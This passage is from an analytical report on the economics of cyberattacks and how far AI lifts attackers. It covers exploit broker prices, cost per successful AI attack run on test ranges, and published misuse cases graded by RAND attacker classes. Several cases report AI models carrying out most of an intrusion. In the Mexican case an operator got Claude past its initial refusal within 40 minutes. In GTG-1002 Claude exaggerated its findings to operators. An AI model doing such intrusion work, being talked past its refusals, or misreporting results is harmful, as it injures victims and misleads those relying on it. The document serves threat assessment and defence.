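Brokers pay more than the contest because the buyer gets a secret that still works, while the contest's organisers tell the vendor. Vendors have raised their own offers too. Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million in October 2025, in an announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025), and its bonuses could more than double that. Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024, according to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*

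The firewall row matters most to an ordinary company. An attacker who wants its files doesn't need a $7 million exploit for a director's phone if a $100,000 firewall exploit will get them. TrendAI argues that exploits for such devices are badly underpriced for the access they give, and that this is why cost-conscious states prefer them. TrendAI sells protection against these attacks, but anyone can check the price gap on the published list.

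Even $100,000 usually overestimates what an attacker must spend. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20 per cent of breaches, stolen or abused logins in 22 per cent and deceptive messages in 16 per cent. Attackers switch to the cheapest route, so an exploit's price is at best an upper limit on the cost of breaking into the system that contains the flaw.

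### Why prices move

Crowdfense's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Sellers and brokers attribute much of the rise to better security, which makes exploits take longer to build, but Red Hot Cyber also attributes part of it to growing demand. The increase therefore doesn't establish that phones became three times harder to attack, because a price can triple when more governments want to buy, even if the phones stay the same.

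Prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with a product's security. In 2019 the broker Zerodium cut its top iPhone offer by $500,000 to $2 million, while its top Android offer was $2.5 million. CERT-EU (2019) suggested that Android's security might be overtaking Apple's, but a glut of iPhone exploits could also have lowered the price.

Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of producing an exploit from its price. In their model, the price depends on how useful the result is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and the available substitutes. Production cost limits supply but doesn't set the price by itself. A defender who wants to know how much effort an attack takes would need the production cost, which brokers don't publish.

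### Offers and sales

A list price is what a buyer says it might pay for the best version of an exploit. Security Affairs quoted a Crowdfense announcement that gave a range of $10,000 to $9 million per successful submission. According to SecurityWeek, the head of Operation Zero, a Russian broker that has advertised up to $20 million, said that Crowdfense and Zerodium probably paid more than their published lists showed. He is a competitor and was guessing, but if he is right, the listed prices are too low as well as imprecise.

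Some offers to buy exploits may have no money behind them. Krebs on Security (2026) found that two convicted felons, whose recent ventures included fake intelligence companies, run a start-up that advertises million-dollar payouts for exploits. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unfinished reference site, grades its evidence. It rates a leaked invoice for €960,000 highly, but marks Operation Zero's $20 million price as "offer only" and a $30,000 exploit for Fortinet's firewall software on a criminal forum as "listing only".

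Court cases give better evidence, though there are few. In February 2026 a US court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months in prison for stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the sale at "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency and the contractor's loss at $35 million. Investigators identified the buyer as Operation Zero and said it had paid $1.3 million, according to Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026).

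The thief received about $160,000 per component, less than one per cent of the broker's advertised maximum. The two prices are not directly comparable, because a component is only part of a full exploit and stolen goods sell at a discount. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution when estimating an attacker's budget from a price list. The value of the eight components also depends on how it is measured. The thief received $1.3 million, prosecutors say he sold them for $4 million, and the owner lost $35 million.

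### How long an exploit lasts

The price of an exploit also depends on how long it will work. RAND's 2017 study of zero-days examined more than 200 exploits and estimated that they stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. Building an exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found a suitable flaw. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 6 per cent of a given stock within a year. A few weeks of skilled work could therefore give an attacker years of access, and the attacker could accumulate a stock slowly.

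d'Antoine, the head of an exploit research firm, expects some zero-days to have much shorter lives. In August 2026, she proposed the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that someone else will soon find it. She argues that such an exploit is worth as much as an ordinary zero-day, but only briefly (d'Antoine, 2026, *Introducing the Half-Day*). This is a forecast, since she offers no measured lifetime.

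The volume of fixes supports her argument. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified 271 of the bugs it fixed in one version of Firefox. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities in September 2026, a record that was already about ten times its usual monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October. Nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers had already found and were keeping for later use.

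If exploits stop working sooner, an attacker needs much more money to maintain access, even at the same price per exploit. A $1 million exploit that works for five years costs $200,000 per year of access. If it works for six months, a year of access costs $2 million, and an attacker who wants continuous access needs a team or supplier that can keep replacing exploits.

Published price lists are slow to reflect the effect of AI tools. Crowdfense's prices in TrendAI's compilation date from 2024, before most of the tools d'Antoine describes.

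### Full cost and marginal cost

Security analysts often estimate an attack's feasibility from its price. RAND gives the example of an analyst who reasons that a certain kind of Chrome exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND objects that this overstates the cost to a state that already has tools. Such a state pays only the marginal cost of one more attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a state spends $5 million on an exploit and the servers to use it, and each attack then costs $20,000 in staff time. The average cost over 50 attacks is $120,000, but the fifty-first costs only $20,000. A criminal group starting from nothing would pay $5,020,000 for its first attack. A defender might conclude that only an attacker with $5 million to spare would target a mid-sized engineering firm. That would be true of the criminal group, but the state could add the firm to its targets for $20,000.

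The marginal cost of an attack includes the risk of exposing the exploit as well as staff time. If each attack carries a 2 per cent chance that someone will discover and fix the flaw, the state loses an expected $100,000 each time (2 per cent of $5 million). Adding $20,000 of staff time brings the cost of the next attack to about $120,000. This is why states save their best exploits for important targets and use cheap firewall flaws elsewhere. States are also less careful with short-lived exploits, because one that will stop working next month is hardly worth protecting.

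A system therefore doesn't have one price. It has a different price for each attacker, depending on what that attacker already owns.

### What money doesn't buy

Some of what an attacker needs isn't for sale, or is sold only to certain buyers. Williams' employer sold its software only to the US government and selected allies, so a criminal could not have bought it legally at any price. Operation Zero got it from Williams, who was willing to risk prison.

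Buyers also have to trust sellers. d'Antoine says that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying, and that exploits lose value the longer they stay on the market. Both sides therefore prefer partners they know. A newcomer with $1 million risks paying for an exploit that doesn't work, or that the seller has also sold to someone else. Williams' contracts included periodic payments for follow-on support, so a buyer needed a continuing relationship with the seller as well as money.

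Price is a good measure of what an attacker buys, but it poorly reflects the relationships that make those purchases possible. Money can also save an attacker only some time. A rich attacker can hire more people to search for a flaw or buy an existing exploit, but can't ensure that a broker has the right one on the day it's needed. Paying for an exploit also doesn't give the buyer a government's protection from prosecution.

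### What an AI attempt costs

AI changes attack costs more directly than it changes exploit prices, because an attacker can pay for an attempt by a model without finding a seller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures such attempts on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack by itself. One run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open-weight models roughly match closed models released four to seven months earlier.

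| Model | Type | One range run | One short task that both models in the pair always solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek's $1.19 run was a weaker attempt, since its model got less far on the range than an older and cheaper Claude model. Real costs may also differ from these figures, which use the developers' advertised prices, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. Even so, the most expensive run in the table costs less than a tenth of the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker.

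Spending more on a model raises an attacker's success rate, but with diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attacker with 100 times the budget can double the tokens fewer than seven times. If each doubling adds three points, that attacker's success rate is about 20 points higher. AI spending alone therefore gives rich attackers a smaller advantage than their budgets suggest.

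Running the model is also only part of the cost of finding a usable flaw. Pesoli and colleagues add the cost of checking the model's reports, then divide the total by the number of genuine ones. With invented figures, 1,000 reports at $10 each cost $10,000. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each report, that adds $100,000. If 50 reports are genuine, each real flaw costs $2,200, of which only $200 is for the model. Turning the flaw into a reliable exploit costs more, so cheap reports don't imply that a $7 million phone exploit will soon cost $200. A model that can check its own findings would remove much of the $100,000, which would reduce the total far more than a cheaper model would.

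### What $10,000 buys

RAND's OC2 category covers operations by one professional with a budget of up to $10,000. Estimating what that budget buys in AI attempts requires a cost per attempt and a success rate from the same test. For example, combining AISI's $85 per attempt with Claude Mythos Preview's success rate would be wrong, because the models that cost $85 per attempt never finished the cyber range that Mythos finished.

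Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, publishes the average cost of a run together with the success rate. One challenge in its *When Success Rates Mislead* required a model to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and then move between machines inside a network. A run cost $40.18 on average, and 4.16 per cent of runs succeeded.

1. $10,000 ÷ $40.18 pays for about 248 runs.
2. 248 × 4.16 per cent gives about ten successes, at roughly $965 each.
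3. The chance that all 248 runs fail is 0.9584²⁴⁸, or about 1 in 40,000.

On a second challenge, which involved a misused encryption method, each run cost $3.81 and 1.7 per cent of runs succeeded, which comes to $224 per success, or about 45 successes for $10,000. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both tasks as practically solved. It reports cost per success because a reader who saw only the success rates would probably conclude that the model couldn't do either task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) similarly object that security tests commonly measure peak ability under generous budgets.

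An attacker might pay less. Successful runs on the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, because a run stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run continues to its limit. Most of the $965 went on failed runs, so an attacker who could recognise a hopeless run early would save some of it. Prices also fall, and Irregular suggests that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year. However, Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* points out that cost per success excludes the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to supervise it.

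The bigger problem is that a test lets the model fail any number of times. AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model starts with access to the network. For these reasons, AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it can't be sure the model could attack a well-defended system. When AISI tested AI agents against its own live systems, its monitoring flagged their repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Test builders also usually plant the flaws, which guarantees that a solution exists. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tries to correct this by using real software.

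Suppose that after each failed run there is some chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. If *p* is the chance that a run succeeds and *d* is the chance of detection after a failure, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

The table applies this to Irregular's network challenge. The detection rates are invented.

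| Chance of detection after each failure | Chance of ever succeeding against one target | Average spending before success or exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Almost certain | $965 |
| 5% | 46% | $449 |
| 20% | 18% | $172 |
| 50% | 8% | $77 |

At a 20 per cent detection rate, the attacker usually fails after spending $172 on about four runs. The other $9,800 is useless against that company because the attacker has no attempts left. Even these odds overstate the attacker's chances, since they assume that the company's defences catch failed runs but don't make any single run less likely to work.

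An attacker who doesn't care which company he gets into can spend the rest of his money attacking others. At the same detection rate, $10,000 covers about 58 companies and gets him into about ten of them, as many as he would get into with no detection. Cost per success is therefore a fair measure of the danger from criminals who attack whoever is easiest. It is much less informative about an attacker who wants one particular developer's model weights, because he values a high chance of success in a few quiet attempts more than thousands of cheap ones.

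## Which attackers have used AI to work above their expected level?

Since mid-2025, AI companies and security researchers have published cases of people using AI against real victims, who can notice an intrusion and respond. To show that an attacker worked above their level, a case needs evidence of three things:

- the skill, staff and money the attacker had without AI
- how much of the work AI did, because a bought tool or an unseen partner could also explain a surprising result
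- an effect that used to take a stronger attacker

RAND's classes can serve as the levels. An attacker's expected class depends on their own people, skill, time and budget. The class of the attack's effect is the lowest one whose reference team could have achieved the same effect with 2024 tools. An attacker has worked above their level if the effect's class is higher than their expected class.

### A lone attacker and his logs

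In June 2026 the research group OALABS published an unusually complete record of one attacker, who had been running AI coding agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working files and gave them to OALABS. The files held more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

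The logs are strong evidence of how much the models did. The attacker often typed only vague instructions, and the models found weaknesses, wrote the programs and collected the data. The evidence about how skilled he was is weaker. OALABS judged that he lacked much of the expertise the agents supplied, and he was careless enough to ask Claude to edit a CV containing his full name, which helped the researchers trace him. But a skilled attacker can also be careless, or give short instructions because he is in a hurry.

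The attacker's skill and money probably fit OC1. Breaching fourteen companies looks more like OC2, the work of a single broadly capable professional, so he seems to have risen by one class. He used copies of Claude stolen from other people, so the AI may have cost him almost nothing. The logs don't confirm that he made any money from what he took.

### Six hundred firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon Web Services, 2026) describes a larger campaign. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 corporate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker seemed to be after money and had no known state backing. They used AI models from at least two companies to plan the attacks and write the tools.

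This case has the best evidence of low skill, because AWS could see what happened when the AI's plans failed. The attacker left plans and notes on an unprotected server, and the notes recorded repeated failures against up-to-date systems. The attacker couldn't repair a failed attempt or think of another approach, and moved on to easier victims. An AI company that sees only a user's requests has to guess whether that user could have managed alone.

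The effect is harder to grade. AWS says a campaign on this scale would previously have required a significantly larger and more skilled team. In several organisations the attacker obtained every staff member's login data and then targeted the backups, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware. However, AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls, which their owners had left reachable from the internet with weak passwords and no second login check.

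RAND grades indiscriminate attacks as OC1, so the campaign is best described as many OC1 attacks, at a rate of more than 15 firewalls a day. This attacker posed little new danger to organisations with strong passwords and current updates, but made those without them much more likely to be attacked.

### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude carried out much of the intrusion, chose which data to take and worked out how much each victim might pay. Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now achieve "the impact of an entire cybercriminal team".

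There is good evidence that AI did the work, but little that the criminal was weak without it. They had given Claude a standing file of their preferred methods, which suggests that they already knew how to carry out such attacks. OC2 is a reasonable guess for their own level. If that is right, AI let a competent professional attack many victims at once, and it is unclear whether that counts as a higher class. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

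In the same report, Anthropic describes a UK-based ransomware seller who seemed unable to write the encryption or fix bugs in the program without Claude's help. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Apparently the seller couldn't have made the product at all without Claude, which is a stronger claim than that Claude sped up the work. But Anthropic inferred this from the seller's requests, and a capable programmer who hands tedious work to a model makes similar ones.

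The ransomware case also offers no attack to grade, because Anthropic names no victims and RAND's classes apply to operations, not products. AI changed who could supply ransomware, but it gave buyers little that was new, since cheap attack kits were on sale long before.

The quality of such products is uncertain too. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, takes a sceptical view of AI-enabled attacks in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. It notes that two ransomware programs share encryption flaws from the same AI-generated template, and that less skilled users often fail to recognise a model's mistakes. Anthropic considered the UK seller's ransomware capable, but nobody has published evidence of how it performed for its buyers.

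### Capable people with more reach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit, the security company that investigated, attributed the campaign to one person using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. AI generated and executed about 75 per cent of the commands run on the victims' systems, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability*. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* cites the same company but attributes the campaign to "a small group of individuals".

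CSIS accepts that there was one operator but calls that person capable. Claude at first refused to help, but 40 minutes later the operator had it working on the live attack. The operator then directed every stage. CSIS still thinks this person achieved far more than they could have without AI.

The attacker's resources fit OC2, except that the campaign lasted nearly two months. Breaking into nine agencies in that time is closer to what ten professionals could do, so the effect probably reaches OC3. If the attacker was a small group, as Live Science reports, the rise in capability is smaller. The amount of data stolen is a poor measure of the attacker's skill because it mostly reflects how much the agencies held. Live Science reports 195 million identities and tax records, but Mexico has about 130 million people, so the count must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

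Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another lone operator, a French-speaking hacktivist. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist kept a list of 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search service that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted political movement. The hacktivist used the AI for a month with access keys stolen from other customers.

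The hacktivist also used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and the exploit worked against at least four sites. That would place them in the Defense Science Board's Tier III, which in 2013 implied money and expertise. Anthropic says that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and patient intruders who usually work for states. But it gives no separate evidence of what this person could do without Claude. It also says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. The way of exploiting the flaw may therefore have been familiar even though the flaw was new, which would make the exploit weaker evidence of exceptional ability.

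A third Anthropic case is the best evidence that AI can make an attack more sophisticated as well as larger. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations, and Anthropic identified two of its operators as computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group used Claude to search security products for unknown vulnerabilities while its members were away from their computers. Its members confirmed several in their own laboratory, and one automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

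Students who run their own supply of zero-days would be well above the level most defenders expect of students. The group's expected level is uncertain, though, because Anthropic doesn't say how many other members the group had or who, if anyone, paid them. Some of the material the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. Its confirmed thefts, which included student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency in South-East Asia, were less impressive than its research.

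### Attacks by attackers of unknown strength

Google has reported fast and sophisticated attacks, but the published accounts reveal less about the attackers. In September 2026, Google said an attacker had used AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), investigators suspected a financially motivated actor. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems before setting up the agents.

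SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the same campaign to TeamPCP, a group that has been compromising public software libraries since March 2026. If that is right, the attackers were already skilled and AI made them faster. Otherwise, their expected level is unknown. Either way, six hours is strikingly fast, but it doesn't show that a weaker attacker did a stronger one's work.

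Earlier in the year, Larsen (2026) reported in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that his team at Google had for the first time identified a cybercriminal using a zero-day that the team believed AI had helped to develop. Well-funded criminals could already buy zero-days or pay specialists to find them, so the case would count as working above the expected level only if this criminal could have done neither.

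### The state group GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

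Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

If people supplied only 10 to 20 per cent of the effort, each operator would have done roughly five to ten times as much work as they could alone. The real gain was smaller because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated, claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

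A saving of that size matters less to a group that already has plenty of staff. OC4's reference team has 100 people, and GTG-1002 also seems to have had other teams it could hand its access to. The group relied mostly on freely available tools, and a leading state's hackers could already do everything Anthropic describes. AI let the group do the same kind of work with fewer people, and its operation stayed within OC4 or perhaps fell below it.

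The same saving would mean much more to a single professional. An OC2 attacker who could do ten times as much work would match the labour of OC3's ten-person reference team, but not its budget or infrastructure. Anthropic suggested in November 2025 that less experienced and less resourced groups might be able to run such attacks. By September 2026 it reported that every class of actor it had investigated was using GTG-1002's way of working.

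Anthropic says that intent, not sophistication, is now the main difference between state and criminal attackers. Its cases support a narrower claim, that both now use similar methods and can handle many victims at once. A Russian espionage operator in the same report pursued specific Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and its AI agents rebuilt its tools whenever security products began to recognise them. The firewall attacker, by contrast, gave up on well-protected targets.

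### How far the attackers rose

RAND has not graded these cases, so the classes below are estimates based on its definitions. Each campaign is counted as one operation, except for the firewalls.

| Case | Class by own resources | Class by effect | What is least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker, 14 companies | OC1 | OC2 | How well the companies were defended |
| Firewalls in over 55 countries | OC1 or OC2 | OC1 for each victim | Whether the volume needed a larger team |
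| Data extortion, 17 organisations | OC2 | OC2 or OC3 | The criminal's own skill |
| Ransomware seller | OC1 | No attack to grade | Whether the product worked for buyers |
| Nine Mexican agencies | OC2 | OC3 | Whether one person acted alone |
| Hacktivist, 14 of 42 targets | OC1 or OC2 | OC2 or OC3 | The hacktivist's own skill |
| Group with student members | OC2 or OC3 | OC3 | The group's size and backing |
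| GTG-1002 | OC4 | OC3 or OC4 | How hard the victims were to enter |

The lone attacker and the Mexican case are the clearest examples of attackers working above their expected level with AI, in each case by about one class. None of the non-state attackers came near OC4.

Several grades depend on what counts as one operation. The extortion of 17 organisations in a month belongs in OC3 if it was a single operation, because it took a team's worth of labour, but it was 17 OC2 attacks if each victim was a separate operation. Counting each victim separately is better for an organisation choosing its defences, because it only has to withstand the attack on itself. A government that wants to know how much damage one person can do should count the whole campaign.

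Scale alone is weak evidence of sophistication. An attacker who can break into 600 badly protected networks may be unable to enter one well-protected network, and AI may improve the first ability long before the second. The zero-days that the student group found are better evidence that AI has improved the second, because they could work against defenders who install every update.

It is also hard to establish what level of attacker a given attack required before AI. Lone hackers broke into large organisations long before capable AI models existed. When Anthropic or AWS says that a campaign would once have required a team, that is an expert opinion, and nobody has tested it by asking people of similar skill to try the same work without AI.

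### How these cases became public

Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its study of 832 banned accounts covers a broader group but also includes only people Anthropic caught. Neither includes people who used only other companies' models.

The two least skilled attackers became known because they were careless. One kept his files on a victim's server, and the other left notes where Amazon could read them. A more careful attacker with the same help from AI might never have been discovered, so the public cases may make these attackers seem less skilled than they usually are. The public cases may also leave out attackers who use open-weight models. Uren argues in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the attacker in the OALABS case could now get the same automation from a model running on his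 own computer, in which case no AI company would have a record of his requests.

Failures are even less visible. The hacktivist got into a third of the listed targets, and GTG-1002 got into a handful of about 30, but most of the other accounts don't give the number of attempts. People who asked a model for help and achieved nothing rarely appear, so the cases can show that some attackers have risen a level, but not how often people who try to do so succeed.

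Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and stole access keys from at least one AI vendor. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen attempts to get it all failed.

The companies that publish these cases also have something to gain. An AI developer that reports misuse draws attention to how powerful its models are and how closely it watches them, although it also admits that its product helped criminals. AWS ends its account by recommending several of its own security services. Most victims are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how strong their defences were, which is what they would most need to know to judge whether an attacker had worked above its expected level.

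## How much does AI lift attackers, and whom does it lift most?

Individual cases can't show how much AI helps attackers in general, but three organizations have gathered broader evidence. Anthropic scored hundreds of the accounts it banned, SaferAI collected expert estimates, and AISI measured what models can do without human help. None of them ran the most direct test, in which people of different skill levels attempt the same attack with and without AI.

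### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, then matched that activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

They gave each account a risk score out of 100:

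- up to 35 points for threat, which includes how clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed and how they tried to avoid detection
- up to 35 points for vulnerability, meaning how far the model could help with the harm, and how much the user's way of reaching the model let it act by itself
- up to 30 points for impact, whether actual or potential

Standard risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a high score. The score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves; it doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

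The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their scoring method could also explain some of it. A more capable model can raise an account's vulnerability points even if the user achieves nothing more with it. If many accounts were just below the medium threshold, a small rise in the average score would move many of them over it.

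The median account used 16 techniques in each half of the year. Guru and colleagues say that five years ago this breadth might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation. Now the number of techniques correlates only weakly with the risk score (0.27) and accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in it. Technical skill correlates about as weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

Most users wanted help preparing an attack, and 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools. Only 54 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and they averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gives such activities the most weight. In the second half of the year, more low- and mid-skilled users asked for help with live operations.

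Guru and colleagues expect the most dangerous attackers to stand out by the software they build around a model, which lets it carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for a person. Their main evidence is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Technique counts can therefore miss something important, but one case isn't enough to establish that this kind of software separates attackers in general. GTG-1002 was also well staffed, so its software may be a product of the skill and resources that the older measures are meant to capture.

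The skill grades may also be inaccurate, because Claude inferred them from users' prompts and tool use, and a careless expert could look like a novice. Random errors in the grades would weaken their correlation with risk, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.28. The study also has no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how much Claude added to what these people could already do.

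### SaferAI's nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* tries to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. For each of nine kinds of attack, the SaferAI team estimated the yearly harm if attackers got no useful help from AI. It then asked how the parts of that estimate, such as the number of attackers, would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain tasks from the security benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench.

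Human experts estimated these changes for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms by OC3 groups. The team invited 43 experts, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. Each had to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, personas played by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

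| Attacker | Scenario | Estimated yearly harm with the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing (deceptive messages) | Rose the most |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought logins | Rose |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Rose |
| OC3 | Flooding a service until it fails | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fell |
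| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Rose |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Rose |
| OC5 | Espionage | Fell |

AI increased the harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The weakest class of attackers gained the most and the strongest class lost, but the SaferAI team found no consistent advantage for low-level or high-level attackers across the scenarios.

It seems odd that AI would make OC5 spies less effective, since they could simply not use it. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of 2025 would slow skilled operators down and mislead them. But part of the fall comes from how the team converted the estimates into averages. For quantities such as damage, it used a formula that depends on the extremes as well as the most likely value:

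average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack without AI does between $1 million and $30 million of damage, most likely $2 million, with an average of $6.5 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million, but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $4 million. The modelled average drops by 60 per cent, to about $2.6 million, even though the expert expects AI to make a typical attack worse. The team noticed that its simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

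The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human ones. On the scenario both groups assessed, their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. In some comparisons, the human experts estimated an increase in total harm more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts underestimated some scenarios more than others, the comparison between classes could be wrong even where the direction of change is right. The SaferAI team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

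The estimates also apply only to AI as of October 2025. The team separately estimated much higher expected harm from a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that Claude Mythos Preview has since become the first model to solve all of Cybench. That meets the condition for one of the two benchmarks, although Anthropic has restricted access to the model.

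### Do better-defended targets come within reach?

The paired ransomware and sabotage scenarios have the same class of attacker but victims of different sizes. If AI made harder targets feasible to attack, the numbers of attackers and successful attacks should grow faster for large victims than for small ones.

The number of ransomware groups attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. More attackers turned to large infrastructure sites, but successful attacks rose less on those sites than on small ones. AI might be encouraging groups to attack harder targets without helping as many of them succeed.

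These pairs can't show whether AI would let a hobbyist attack a power station, because the attacker's class never changes. The method also works poorly for any attack that doesn't happen today. It expresses uplift as a multiple of the starting figure, so if that figure is zero, the estimate with AI is also zero. The SaferAI team acknowledges this limit, giving the example of amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant.

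Meserole expects AI to widen attackers' choice of targets in the other direction, toward small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. These operators often have weak defences, but skilled attackers may not have found them worth the effort. As AI automates more of the work, attacking them becomes worthwhile. His argument is consistent with SaferAI's ransomware estimates. A small utility may therefore need to prepare for more capable attackers than before, even if those attackers are no better at breaking into a large one.

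### What models can do alone

AISI's cyber ranges involve no human attacker, so they don't measure uplift directly. But if a model can take over a test network by itself, anyone, even a novice, who can get the model and start it can do at least as well against a real network that resembles the test.

| Range | Model | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
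| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a weakly defended company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had also become the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

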